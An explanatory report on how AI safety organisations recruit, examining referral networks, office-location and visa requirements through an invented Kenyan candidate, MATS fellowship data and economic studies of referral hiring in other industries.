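# Network hiring, location and visa limits in AI safety recruitment

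## What keeps a qualified applicant out of the hiring pool?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, study the internal workings of neural networks (interpretability) and develop ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. Others write policy, advise governments, campaign, make grants or run the organisations that do this work.

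AI safety employers reject most applicants, yet many of them report that they cannot find enough people to hire. Three features of their recruitment may help explain this, because each can exclude capable people for reasons unrelated to ability. Employers find many of their staff through people they already know. Many jobs require working from an office in one of a few cities, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Foreign candidates usually need a visa before starting work, and some government posts also require a particular nationality.

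### Employers and the size of the field

The employers range from the companies that build the most advanced models to research groups of two or three people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists more than a hundred of them and estimates their combined safety staff at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The table gives McAleese's estimates for some employers of each type.

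| Type of employer | Typical work | Examples, in full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Safety research on their own models; safeguards in products | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 25 |
| Independent research groups | Testing models; research on oversight and control | METR 31, Apollo Research 19, Redwood Research 10 |
| University groups | Academic research | David Krueger's group at Cambridge 15, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 |
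| Policy institutes | Research and advice for governments | GovAI 40, Centre for Security and Emerging Technology 20 |
| Government bodies | Testing models; regulation and standards | UK AI Security Institute 75, European AI Office 50, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10 |
| Training programmes | Placing newcomers with experienced mentors | MATS 20 |

McAleese found the organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then estimated from their websites how many of the staff worked on safety. Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted about 18 technical staff there, not 10, and said the list was missing Chinese groups and academics who do safety work under another name. McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre thought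 that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. The estimates also leave out Anthropic's policy staff. The omissions probably outweigh the overcounting, so 1,100 is a better estimate of the number of people employed at AI safety organisations than of everyone who does such work.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed the published material on hiring in the field in April 2026 and listed a reliable headcount among the things still missing. If McAleese's growth rates held (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for the rest), the total would have reached about 1,400 by autumn 2026. Advertised demand seems to have risen faster. LinkedIn's chief executive reported a 91% rise in AI safety vacancies over twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. But LinkedIn's category is broad,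 and much of it, such as policy enforcement at large technology companies, falls outside McAleese's count.

### The queue and the shortage

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that METR's growth was limited by people, not money. It had 35 staff, wanted many times that number and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, told prospective applicants that the main obstacle to its monitoring work was a shortage of staff. New laws could worsen the shortage. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the skills to do the outside audits that American legislators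 want for AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months.

Applicants still far outnumber places. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist*, an advert for a recruiter, describes the task of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, or one in 500. Many fellowships (paid, fixed-term research or training programmes with a mentor) accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Zurek's count. Even at that rate, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice McAleese's figure for the whole field a year earlier.

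The people who apply may not be the people employers need, which could explain much of this mismatch even without the effects of networks, cities or visas. Zurek heard that generalist posts, such as operations and programme management, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and attributed the difficulty to a shortage of senior researchers. With so few people free to supervise newcomers, organisations hire those who can work alone from the start. Public vacancies are consistent with this explanation. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a 2026 tally of openings at eight safety organisations, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were open to someone early in a career. MATS Research also found that some larger organisations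 had the capacity to take on more people but no approval for the extra posts.

None of this evidence is strong. Zurek was passing on anecdotes about the generalist posts, and MATS Research calls its own findings a synthesis of impressions. Still, it is enough to show that rejecting an applicant does not necessarily mean losing a researcher. But an employer's conclusion that nobody suitable applied covers only the applicants it looked at, and leaves out people who didn't think it worth applying.

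An employer's *effective hiring pool* is the set of qualified people whom it would notice, who can work where the job is, and who are legally allowed to take it. Some people fail to get a job because they lack a skill it requires. A qualified person may also miss out because the vacancy never reached them or because nobody read their application carefully. Others cannot move to Berkeley or London, perhaps because of a partner's job or a sick parent, and some are willing to move but are not permitted to work there. These differences matter for fixing the shortage because further training does not help people whom no employer noticed or who were refused a visa.

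### One hiring round, from sourcing to the first day

Consider an invented candidate, Wanjiru, a Kenyan citizen who lives in Nairobi. She has spent eight years building large machine-learning systems, and she writes open-source software for testing language models in her spare time. Suppose she is good enough for the jobs she wants, so only the three filters stand in her way.

A hiring round begins with sourcing, when the employer chooses whom to tell about the post. A referral is a recommendation from a current employee or trusted contact, and GovAI's recruiter writes to "referral sources" and to the candidates they suggest. Some posts, especially senior ones, are never advertised publicly. MATS Research found that many of the jobs putting safety methods into products go to engineers the AI companies already employ. Wanjiru knows nobody in the field, so she hears only of advertised vacancies.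 The network filter has excluded her from the other jobs, but she won't be counted among their rejected applicants because she never knew to apply.

Wanjiru applies for an advertised job with a CV and answers to a few short questions, as do a great many others. The applicants for a single job might together spend thousands of hours on it, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, while employers sort growing piles of submissions, some of them prepared with AI. Zurek notes that reviewers at the most popular fellowships have very little time for each application. A hurried reviewer may well look for a familiar mentor or programme, and Wanjiru's CV contains neither. If she gets through, the next step at Apollo Research is a 30-minute call about her experience, motivation and practical circumstances. If she does not, she will never learn whether she was unqualified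 or overlooked, because the company cannot give feedback on CVs or screening calls, according to its *Careers at Apollo* page.

Where Wanjiru lives and whom she knows matter least in the work test, a sample task that the employer sets. Apollo Research's test takes two to two and a half hours and is done at home. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes a hiring round in which the team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, then graded the proposals anonymously. The team member who wrote it judged the test and the references to be the two most informative parts of the process, ahead of the interviews. A test like this is Wanjiru's best chance if she reaches it, but only 50 people did in that round. Interviews follow, which she can take by video. Apollo Research typically holds three one-hour interviews and then one with its leadership.

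Location first matters at the work trial, a period of days or weeks spent working with the team before an offer. METR's trial usually lasts about two days, in person. METR refunds travel and lodging and pays candidates for tests and trials, although its *Careers* page makes the pay "subject to visa and other restrictions". A candidate who already lives in Berkeley needs two days off work, while Wanjiru needs long flights, a week's leave and permission to enter the United States for the trial, so immigration rules can affect her before she has an offer.

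Reference checks again favour applicants with connections in the field. GovAI checks references for everyone it interviews. Wanjiru's managers would praise her warmly, but the people MATS Research interviewed gave little weight to generic recommendations and a lot to the judgement of safety researchers they knew.

If Wanjiru gets an offer, she must still be able to live where the job is, and employers differ in how firmly they insist on that. METR expects technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week and asks applicants to mention any difficulty with this. Apollo Research opens every role in both London and San Francisco and works in person by default. GovAI strongly prefers people in its London or Washington office but will consider someone who has to work remotely. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, described their safety team at Google DeepMind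 as flexible on location, though they expected most people to do their best work in San Francisco or London. If Wanjiru had a father to look after in Nairobi, she would drop out at this point or, more likely, would have seen the location requirements in the advert months earlier and not applied.

She is free to move if the law allows it. All three of the smaller employers offer sponsorship, which means they formally back a foreign worker's visa and take on the fees and legal duties involved. METR tells applicants that it "can likely sponsor" a cap-exempt H-1B. The H-1B is the main American temporary visa for skilled workers. The government limits the number each year for most employers, but universities and qualifying nonprofit research organisations are exempt. METR cannot guarantee a visa because the employer does not make the final decision.

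Government employers add further conditions. According to AISI's *Careers*, the UK AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors their visas. Its non-technical roles come under civil service nationality rules, which Commonwealth citizenship satisfies. Wanjiru would qualify as a Kenyan, but a Brazilian with the same CV would need settled status in Britain or some other qualifying tie. Some roles also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence at the lower levels and at least ten at the highest. Wanjiru has none, and doing well on a work test would not make up for that. Zurek writes that policy jobs elsewhere have similar limits, since work on American policy generally requires living in or near Washington, work on EU policy requires living in Brussels, and some public posts require citizenship or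 a clearance.

The last obstacle is the start date. Apollo Research aims to have successful candidates at work within three months of applying. In that time Wanjiru has to finish the hiring round, get a visa, give notice in Nairobi and find somewhere to live, while a rival candidate in London only has to give notice. The company offers relocation support and some flexibility during a move, so she would not necessarily lose the job over a delay. She probably would if her visa were refused, and the company would then lose someone it had already found, tested and chosen.

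## How do AI safety organisations find and vouch for the people they hire?

AI safety organisations advertise jobs, but they also ask people they trust whom to hire. *Network hiring* means finding or choosing staff through people the employer already knows. It can affect a hiring round at the start, when a contact suggests a candidate, and near the end, when the employer asks a trusted referee what the candidate is like to work with.

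### Where the names come from

One of the most detailed accounts of how organisations look for candidates is a recruitment memo that a staff member at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wrote for colleagues and later published. SaferAI had usually drafted an advert, publicised it a little, waited for applications and chosen the best applicant. The staff member thought this was unlikely to find the best person for the job, who probably wouldn't apply.

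In the author's alternative, a recruiter first goes through each SaferAI employee's contacts with them, then asks fellowships and career advisers such as MATS and 80,000 Hours for shortlists. The recruiter also calls well-connected people outside the organisation, because people answering an email rarely stop to think of names. "Who is the best researcher you know?" is too vague a question, and the author had more success asking which of someone's past collaborators was best at a particular task, such as picking out the most strategic questions. If a promising person turns the job down, the recruiter asks who else might suit it. The author had doubted that this would work, but many people who did not want to move were happy to suggest others on a call.

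The author wants SaferAI's staff to list anyone who impresses them, even when there is no vacancy, including strangers they know only from a blog post or a podcast. Most of the other steps favour people with contacts, since they depend on former collaborators remembering a name and, ideally, on someone who can make an introduction. Wanjiru, the invented engineer in Nairobi, would come up only if somebody at SaferAI had noticed her open-source software.

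Some organisations recommend candidates to other employers as well as recruiting for themselves. GovAI would like its hiring specialist to know the field, partly so that they can recommend people when partner organisations ask. Constellation, which hosts research groups and fellowships in Berkeley, created a post for this work. According to its advert *Talent Mobilization Lead*, now closed, the job was mainly to find people "through networks, programs, and referrals" and place them, with personal introductions to employers. A candidate can therefore get from a fellowship to an interview without answering an advert.

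Several employers prefer recruiters who already have contacts, though none of those below requires it. The Center for AI Safety's *Founding Recruiter*, an August 2026 advert from a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, lists an existing network in AI safety, AI policy or machine-learning research under "Nice to Have". Impact Ops, which recruits for AI safety nonprofits, expects candidates for its own recruiting job to have a network in AI safety or in neighbouring communities, mainly effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, in which AI safety has some of its roots. Impact Ops' *Senior Recruitment Specialist* (2026) describes a "thin, relationship-driven talent pool" in which most strong candidates are not looking for a job. In *Recruiter, Pipeline Development* (2025), Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient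 Giving, counted existing networks as a reason to appoint someone at the senior grade.

Other employers put less weight on contacts. FAR.AI, a research institute in Berkeley, did not ask for a network in the field when it advertised for a *Recruiter*, and told applicants that emailing their CV to the team would not affect the decision. In its *Recruiter* advert, Constellation asks for commitment to its mission but not for contacts. MATS wants to fill more than 40 posts within a year and, according to its *Recruiting Lead* advert, plans to do so with adverts, scoring rubrics and work tests. These adverts show how employers intend to recruit, which may differ from how they found their most recent hires.

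### Fellowships as long trial periods

Employers learn most about candidates by working with them, and a fellowship lets them do this before they have a job to offer. MATS pairs its fellows for 12 weeks with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. By the end, a mentor knows how fast a fellow runs experiments, whether the fellow chooses sensible ones and how much help they need. The mentor can then hire the fellow or describe them to a colleague who has a vacancy.

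The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 valued fellowships for this reason, although many found three months too short to tell whether someone who does excellent work under close supervision could also do it alone. Others suggested four-week trials designed purely for assessment. An organisation could then try out four or five times as many people, but the participants would produce less research.

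Former fellows also credit the programme with more than training. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how it had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Replying was voluntary, and alumni who had done well were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate all these benefits. The answers still suggest that contacts and references mattered to former fellows almost as much as what they had learned.

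### Why a trusted reference counts for so much

The people MATS interviewed gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. MATS calls an endorsement "calibrated" when the employer knows the standards of the person giving it. A professor's letter is usually not calibrated because, according to one complaint, every professor calls their students brilliant. But if an experienced safety researcher says that a fellow is among the best they have supervised, an employer who knows the researcher's previous fellows can tell what that means.

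MATS traces this preference to the shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior colleagues before the quality of supervision falls, even if there is money to hire more. If an organisation with no supervision to spare misjudges someone, the new recruit takes up its few supervisors' time. Such an organisation therefore wants strong evidence that a candidate can work independently before making an offer, and people who have watched the candidate work can best provide it.

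The explanation is plausible, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports part of it. BlueDot, which runs free courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They said the hardest people to find were those who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They did not insist on years in the field and would accept a strong record of similar work elsewhere. This supports the claim that employers want independence, but offers no evidence that they need a personal reference to recognise it.

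MATS did not test the remaining steps. If employers depend on references because supervision is scarce, those with supervisors to spare should depend on them less, but MATS did not report whether the larger organisations with room for more staff did so. One person, John Teichman, conducted and analysed all 23 interviews, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. It also has an interest in the result, because a fellowship is worth more to applicants and donors if employers rely on mentors' references. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which reported an earlier round of 31 interviews, offers no check on the later round. When a reader asked how well it had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally assessed it.

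Employers have further reasons for wanting more than a CV. In 2026, interviewers studying career changes spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who ran organisations in the field or matched candidates to jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. A recruiter had met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs when on a call, and others had received CVs that fitted the advert too neatly to be genuine. At one organisation, people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. This supports the employers' view that CVs can mislead, but the organisation discovered the difference through work trials, which candidates can do without knowing anyone.

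A hiring manager may also turn to contacts because an advert cannot convey how good a candidate needs to be. Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, wrote in the discussion beneath Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that putting "senior" in the job title discourages talented young people. He added that inviting anyone who can do a certain task to apply tests their confidence, while asking for people who have already done it excludes those who could learn. A contact who knows what West means by "highly skilled" can apply that standard for him. He thought this worked well, but acknowledged that it meant he did not hire from outside his circle.

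### Does the referee's identity predict anything?

MATS's admissions records allow a partial check on these accounts, though they cover fellowship places, not jobs. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and each could name up to two referees. Mentors' research groups ranked the applicants they wanted, and those near the top received offers. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, an AI system sorted the referees by where they worked. Of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, 19.6% were on at least one group's list, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. These 250 made up about a ninth of all applicants and about a quarter of those ranked.

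A well-placed referee therefore either helped applicants considerably or went along with other strengths that did. The comparison cannot separate the two, because people who have worked at a safety organisation also tend to have relevant experience and may be stronger candidates. Applicants did not need such a referee to be ranked, since roughly three-quarters of those ranked did not have one.

If these referees tell selectors something that the rest of an application doesn't, the people they support should do better once admitted. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested this on 86 fellows in the previous cohort. Mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the other 54 fellows 7.31. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research scored about half a point lower than those without one, which fits the employers'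 complaint about professors. For the 59 fellows whose application scores MATS could compare with their mentors' ratings, the application scores explained about 18% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of referee explained no more.

On these figures, knowing that a referee works in AI safety added nothing to a careful review of the application. This is weaker evidence against the employers than it may seem, because the analysis recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote, and a hiring manager who phones a trusted colleague mainly wants the colleague's opinion. It also covered only people who had already won a place, in one small cohort. The employers are right that applications are a poor guide. Across three cohorts, the contents of applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings (MATS, 2026). Economists have used far larger samples to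 study referrals in other industries.

### Signals that outsiders cannot read

Someone without a trusted referee has to persuade the employer by other means, and many candidates do not know what those are. The career changers in the 2026 interviews had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including law, government and healthcare. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals employers were looking for. One, who had spent a decade in product work, was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another described the same experience differently to each employer, guessing whether that employer cared more about competence or commitment to the cause.

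Employers were often no clearer. Three organisations had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. One person who matched candidates to jobs was told to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, none of which had an agreed definition. Five people on the hiring side described questions meant to reveal a candidate's values that depended on familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had taken part in and whether they used the field's vocabulary. A lawyer who cared a great deal about AI risk could still do badly on all of these.

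The candidates in these interviews are unlikely to be typical. Most came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about hiring problems, which would have attracted people who had experienced them. The interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking, and rejected candidates can be wrong about why an employer turned them down. The five accounts of values questions come from people on the hiring side, who had little reason to make the process sound worse than it was. These accounts therefore deserve more weight, though they cannot show how common such questions are.

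MATS's application form includes one of the few values screens with a published result. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each ordering from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. The aim was to find people who wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that, of the measures of commitment, this score best predicted which applicants the research groups would rank. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high score could come from careful thought about the risks or from having read the same things as the people who chose the reference ordering.

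The organisations BlueDot spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies, so they looked for commitment and motives other than pay. BlueDot also says that employers regard its own 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation, which may be true, though BlueDot was recruiting students for the course at the time.

Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, has described what acquiring such signals can involve. She decided to move into AI safety in late 2025 and volunteered for two organisations in the field. For one she researched users' needs and led the redesign of an events page, and for the other she rebuilt the whole website. Two career advisers told her the field needed her skills, but she seldom saw them asked for on job boards. She took a short course, applied for a longer one, went to a conference in London and redesigned her portfolio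 to make her commitment more visible. After six months of treating her paid work as a side project, she had some promising leads but no contract. Several people had advised her to write in public, but she doubted this was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. West, who read her account as an employer, shared that doubt and said candidates should show success in the kind of work they wanted to do.

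Marais's story is a single case, and it ends before she knew whether her effort had worked, but her difficulty fits Zurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Zurek argued that people normally prove their commitment and learn how the field works through a fellowship, but most fellowships select for research skill. Generalists therefore miss the usual way in, and Zurek concluded that their most promising route to a job was through personal connections. Zurek inferred this from how the fellowships work, not from a count of generalists' hires. Zurek had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on material from MATS, so the review does not independently confirm MATS's findings.

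Many people with useful skills are further from the field than Marais was. In May 2026 a former Google employee publicly invited laid-off technology workers to talk about careers in AI safety and received 27 requests for a call within a day. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, many of those who turned up needed AI safety explained to them. People who had worked on content moderation assumed it was an extension of their old job. Even engineers could not tell which AI safety job corresponded to the one they had lost, and job boards and reading lists overwhelmed them. By July the project had led to several course applications, five personal introductions and two connections with people who were headhunting.

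Relying on contacts can also make candidates less frank. One career changer withheld criticism of an employer's hiring process because the employer was also their referee and was in close touch with other organisations they might approach later. Employers may therefore hear little about problems with their recruitment from the people who know them best.

### A standard reference form

MATS's interviewees proposed that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation, to make mentors' references easier to compare. It would cover research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence. A fellow's prospects would then depend less on whether an employer knew the mentor.

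A form with separate headings may not produce separate judgements. MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows on four dimensions, and the ratings tend to rise and fall together. MATS found that a single factor, which amounts to the mentor's overall opinion, accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. An employer might therefore read the same opinion four times. Even one overall score would be useful if employers knew how generous each mentor was, which would require a record of the mentor's past ratings and of how those fellows turned out. The form would not help people like Marais and Wanjiru, who have no mentor to fill it in.

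### How many hires come through contacts

No AI safety employer appears to have published what share of its hires came through referrals, open adverts or fellowships. A reader of Marais's post mentioned a figure of about 70% for referrals, but it came from a job-search website and was not specific to AI safety.

The nearest substitute is MATS's record of where its fellows went. MATS has had 446 fellows and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. That would be roughly 350 people, equal to a quarter of the field's projected staff of 1,400. The real share is probably lower, because some alumni work in security jobs or university posts that McAleese did not count. Some would also have entered the field without MATS.

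Even an exact figure would not show how the alumni got their jobs. A former fellow might have answered an open advert, passed an anonymous work test and needed the mentor's reference only at the end. Or the mentor might have offered them a job before any advert appeared. Employers would have to record how they first heard of each person they hired, and whether anyone they knew had vouched for that person, to distinguish these cases.

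## Do referrals pick better people, and whom do they leave out?

A referred applicant may be more likely to get a job, may do it better or may stay in it longer, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, an employer who favours referrals would hire more referred people even if they were no better than other employees. Economists have studied all three outcomes, but their subjects were call-centre staff, lorry drivers, grocery workers and online freelancers, not AI safety researchers.

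### Able people tend to know able people

Montgomery's *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes* (1991) explained how referrals could help employers while harming outsiders. In his model, some workers are able and others less so, and an employer cannot tell which until they have done some work. People tend to know others like themselves (homophily), so an able worker's acquaintance is more likely than not to be able too. An employer with an able employee therefore does better by hiring that employee's acquaintance than by hiring a stranger. An employer whose worker has turned out badly hires from the open market rather than from that worker's acquaintances.

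Suppose that half of 100 job seekers are able, and that 40 of the 100 get jobs through able employees. If 80% of those 40 are able, the referred group contains 32 able people, which leaves 18 among the 60 in the open market. The share of able people in the open market falls from 50% to 30%. Employers cannot tell who the 18 are, so they offer all 60 a wage based on the lower share. An able person without contacts therefore earns less than an equally able person with them, and the gap widens as more people find work through acquaintances.

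The argument depends on homophily, here the tendency of able employees to know other able people. Without it, 20 of the 40 would be able and the open market would stay at 50%. The argument also assumes that employers cannot measure ability before they hire. AI safety employers try to measure it with work tests, and the better those tests are, the less Montgomery's problem affects the people who take them. It still affects people rejected at the CV stage.

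Other economists have modelled a referral as giving the employer a clearer idea of how well someone would suit a job, without assuming that referred people are abler. If so, any pay advantage for referred staff should fade as the employer gets to know everybody else, whereas an advantage based on ability should last. Brown, Setren and Topa (2014), in *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, compared these predictions with the records of a US financial company with 2,000 to 5,000 employees. Referred staff started on salaries about 2% higher than those of comparable colleagues. The gap had closed by the third year and reversed from the fifth, which suggests that the company had known more about referred staff at the start, not that they were permanently better. But referred staff were less likely to leave, and that difference did not fade, although the model predicts that it should.

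### Why acquaintances hear of different jobs

A candidate can also learn that a job exists through a referral. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in the 1970s that casual acquaintances, or "weak ties", are especially useful for this. Close friends tend to know one another, so they hear the same news. An acquaintance knows other people and is more likely to hear of a vacancy that the friends haven't. Granovetter (2005) acknowledged that most weak ties carry little of importance, but weak ties are the main links between groups that would otherwise have no contact.

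The same clustering produces networks of people with similar backgrounds. People make friends at university, on courses and at work, and then introduce those friends to each other. An equally capable person who studied and worked elsewhere can be several introductions away from anyone in the network.

Karthik Rajkumar, a computational social scientist at LinkedIn, and colleagues there and at three universities tested the value of weak ties on more than 20 million LinkedIn users. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned users to different versions of its feature that recommends new contacts, and some versions produced more weak ties than others. The researchers measured job moves in the 2015 experiment, which covered more than 4 million people. They counted a move when a user joined a company where a contact already worked, at least a year after the two connected.

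Moderately weak ties were the most likely to lead to a job. The chance that a new contact would lead to one rose with the number of connections the two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. But contacts who exchanged the fewest messages led to the most job moves. Earlier studies without random assignment had found close ties more useful, which MIT News calls the "paradox of weak ties". The researchers found the same when they ignored the random assignment, probably because close contacts have similar careers for other reasons. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones in industries that use a lot of software or suit remote work, though the researchers had no long-run data on job moves by industry.

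None of this shows that the people who moved were good at their new jobs. A set of hiring experiments on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, suggests that close ties may be better for judging quality. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) found that freelancers with stronger ties to their referrers had weaker CVs but did somewhat better work than those CVs would predict. An employer that wants both new names and reliable opinions may need to ask different people for each.

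### The chance of being hired

At the financial company, referred candidates made up 6% of applicants, 21% of interviewees and 29% of hires. Brown and her colleagues had records of 62,127 applications for 315 advertised positions, which led to 340 hires. That works out to about one hire for every 40 referred applicants and one for every 240 of the rest. Among applicants who reached an interview, referred candidates were 14 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those who had applied through a job board, about a third of whom got one.

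Employees may have referred stronger candidates. Brown and colleagues make no causal claim, because they knew little about applicants' education or earlier careers. They cite a study by Fernandez and Galperin that followed people who applied to the same bank more than once. Applications with a referral were about five times as likely to lead to an interview as those without. Because these were repeat applicants, differences between people are less likely to explain the gap, although some applicants may have gained experience between applications.

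Referred people are also easier to recruit. When Pallais and Sands invited freelancers on oDesk to apply for an administrative job, 68% of those referred by a current worker applied, compared with 6% of a random sample of other freelancers. Burks and colleagues (2015) studied nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology, and found that referred applicants were more likely to receive an offer and more likely to accept it. An employer could therefore reasonably prefer referrals even if referred people did no better work.

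### Performance in the job

Comparing a firm's referred and unreferred employees is a poor way to tell whether referrals identify better workers. If a manager takes referrals into account, an unreferred applicant needs a stronger CV to be hired, so the two groups may perform equally well even though the referrals were informative. This could explain why earlier studies disagree. Referred call-centre workers did better than their coworkers in one study, referred bank tellers did worse in another, and Burks and colleagues found little difference on most measures.

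Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by hiring every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. They first hired experienced freelancers in the Philippines and asked them to recommend others, then hired 255 of those recommended and 180 people without referrals. The task was to answer questions about a table of airline flights every other day for 12 days. Referred workers who knew that their referrers would never see their results still submitted work on 76% of the days, 13 percentage points more than unreferred workers. The gap barely changed after controlling for everything on the workers' CVs.

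Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered the same people a different job at what appeared to be an unrelated firm, where their referrers did not work. The 265 who accepted had to answer a daily survey about musicians' Twitter accounts. Referred workers submitted it 76% of the time and the others about 66%, so the advantage did not depend on having a friend at the firm. It also did not seem to come from pressure to repay a favour. In the flight experiment, the researchers had sent some referrers daily reports on their recruits and implied that the referrers' own promotion depended on the results. Those recruits did not perform significantly better, in the statistical sense, than recruits whose referrers received no reports.

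Referral status was still a weak predictor of how any one person would perform. In the second job, it accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether people submitted their work. Reliable workers tended to refer other reliable workers, as assumed in Montgomery's model. People referred by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than those with no referral.

Another experiment tested whether people work better alongside the person who referred them. Pairs of freelancers had to agree on slogans for public service announcements, and each partner received a different requirement that the other could not see. Referred workers did substantially better with their own referrer than with somebody else's. They may have found it easier to talk to a friend, which would help a team but would not make the recruit better at working with strangers.

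Evidence from more skilled jobs is thinner. In the high-technology firms that Burks and colleagues studied, referred employees produced more patents than other employees, and in trucking they had fewer accidents. At the financial company, referred staff were promoted slightly less often than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Promotion is a rough measure of performance, and a well-placed friend can influence it. If friends did help referred staff, it is more surprising that they had no advantage.

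### Staying in the job

In most of the studies, referred people stayed longer. Among the freelancers who took the second oDesk job, 82% of those with a referral applied to continue, compared with about 62% of the others. Burks and colleagues also found that referred workers were substantially less likely to quit. At the financial company, referred staff left at a rate about 16% lower than other staff, a difference just short of statistical significance.

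Results within the company varied widely by grade. The reduction in departures was greatest among support staff and only about 13% or 14% for junior, mid-level and senior employees. Referred executives seemed more likely to leave than other executives, although there were too few of them to be sure. Starting pay followed a similar pattern, with referred support staff starting on 8.6% more than those without a referral and referred executives on 4.5% less.

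Some of the benefit of referrals may come from their effect on people who were not referred. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral schemes in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. The schemes reduced staff departures by 15%, mainly because employees who had not been referred stayed longer than their counterparts in stores without a scheme. The researchers' best explanation is that staff valued having a say in hiring. If they are right, an employer could get much of this benefit by involving staff in recruitment in other ways, such as having them mark work tests.

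Bonuses brought the grocery chain more referrals but worse ones. An earlier version of the study, *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019), reported that when the chain extended the scheme to the whole firm, staff referred few people to grocery jobs and many to other posts, which they considered more attractive. AI safety jobs are probably more like those other posts, so employees may need little encouragement to mention them to friends.

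### Who loses the places

Pallais and Sands used their results to simulate an employer that could hire only half of the applicants and wanted those most likely to submit their work. They first let this employer see only CVs, then both CVs and referrals.

| What the employer could see | Referred applicants hired | Unreferred applicants hired | Days on which those hired submitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
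| CVs only | 58% | 39% | 78.5% |
| CVs and referrals | 79% | 9% | 79.1% |

Unreferred applicants lost about three-quarters of their places to referred applicants who were, as a group, barely more reliable, so the employer gained almost nothing. Hiring the whole pool would have given a submission rate of 71%, so selecting on CVs alone achieved nearly all of the possible improvement. The few unreferred people hired had better CVs than the referred people hired. Each decision was sensible, since a referral did predict better work on average.

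People also tend to refer others like themselves. At the financial company, 63.5% of referrals were between people of the same sex and 71.5% between people of the same race or ethnicity. The company did not release the make-up of its workforce, so it is unclear how many of these matches would have occurred by chance. If most of its staff belonged to one ethnic group, 71.5% might be little different from chance.

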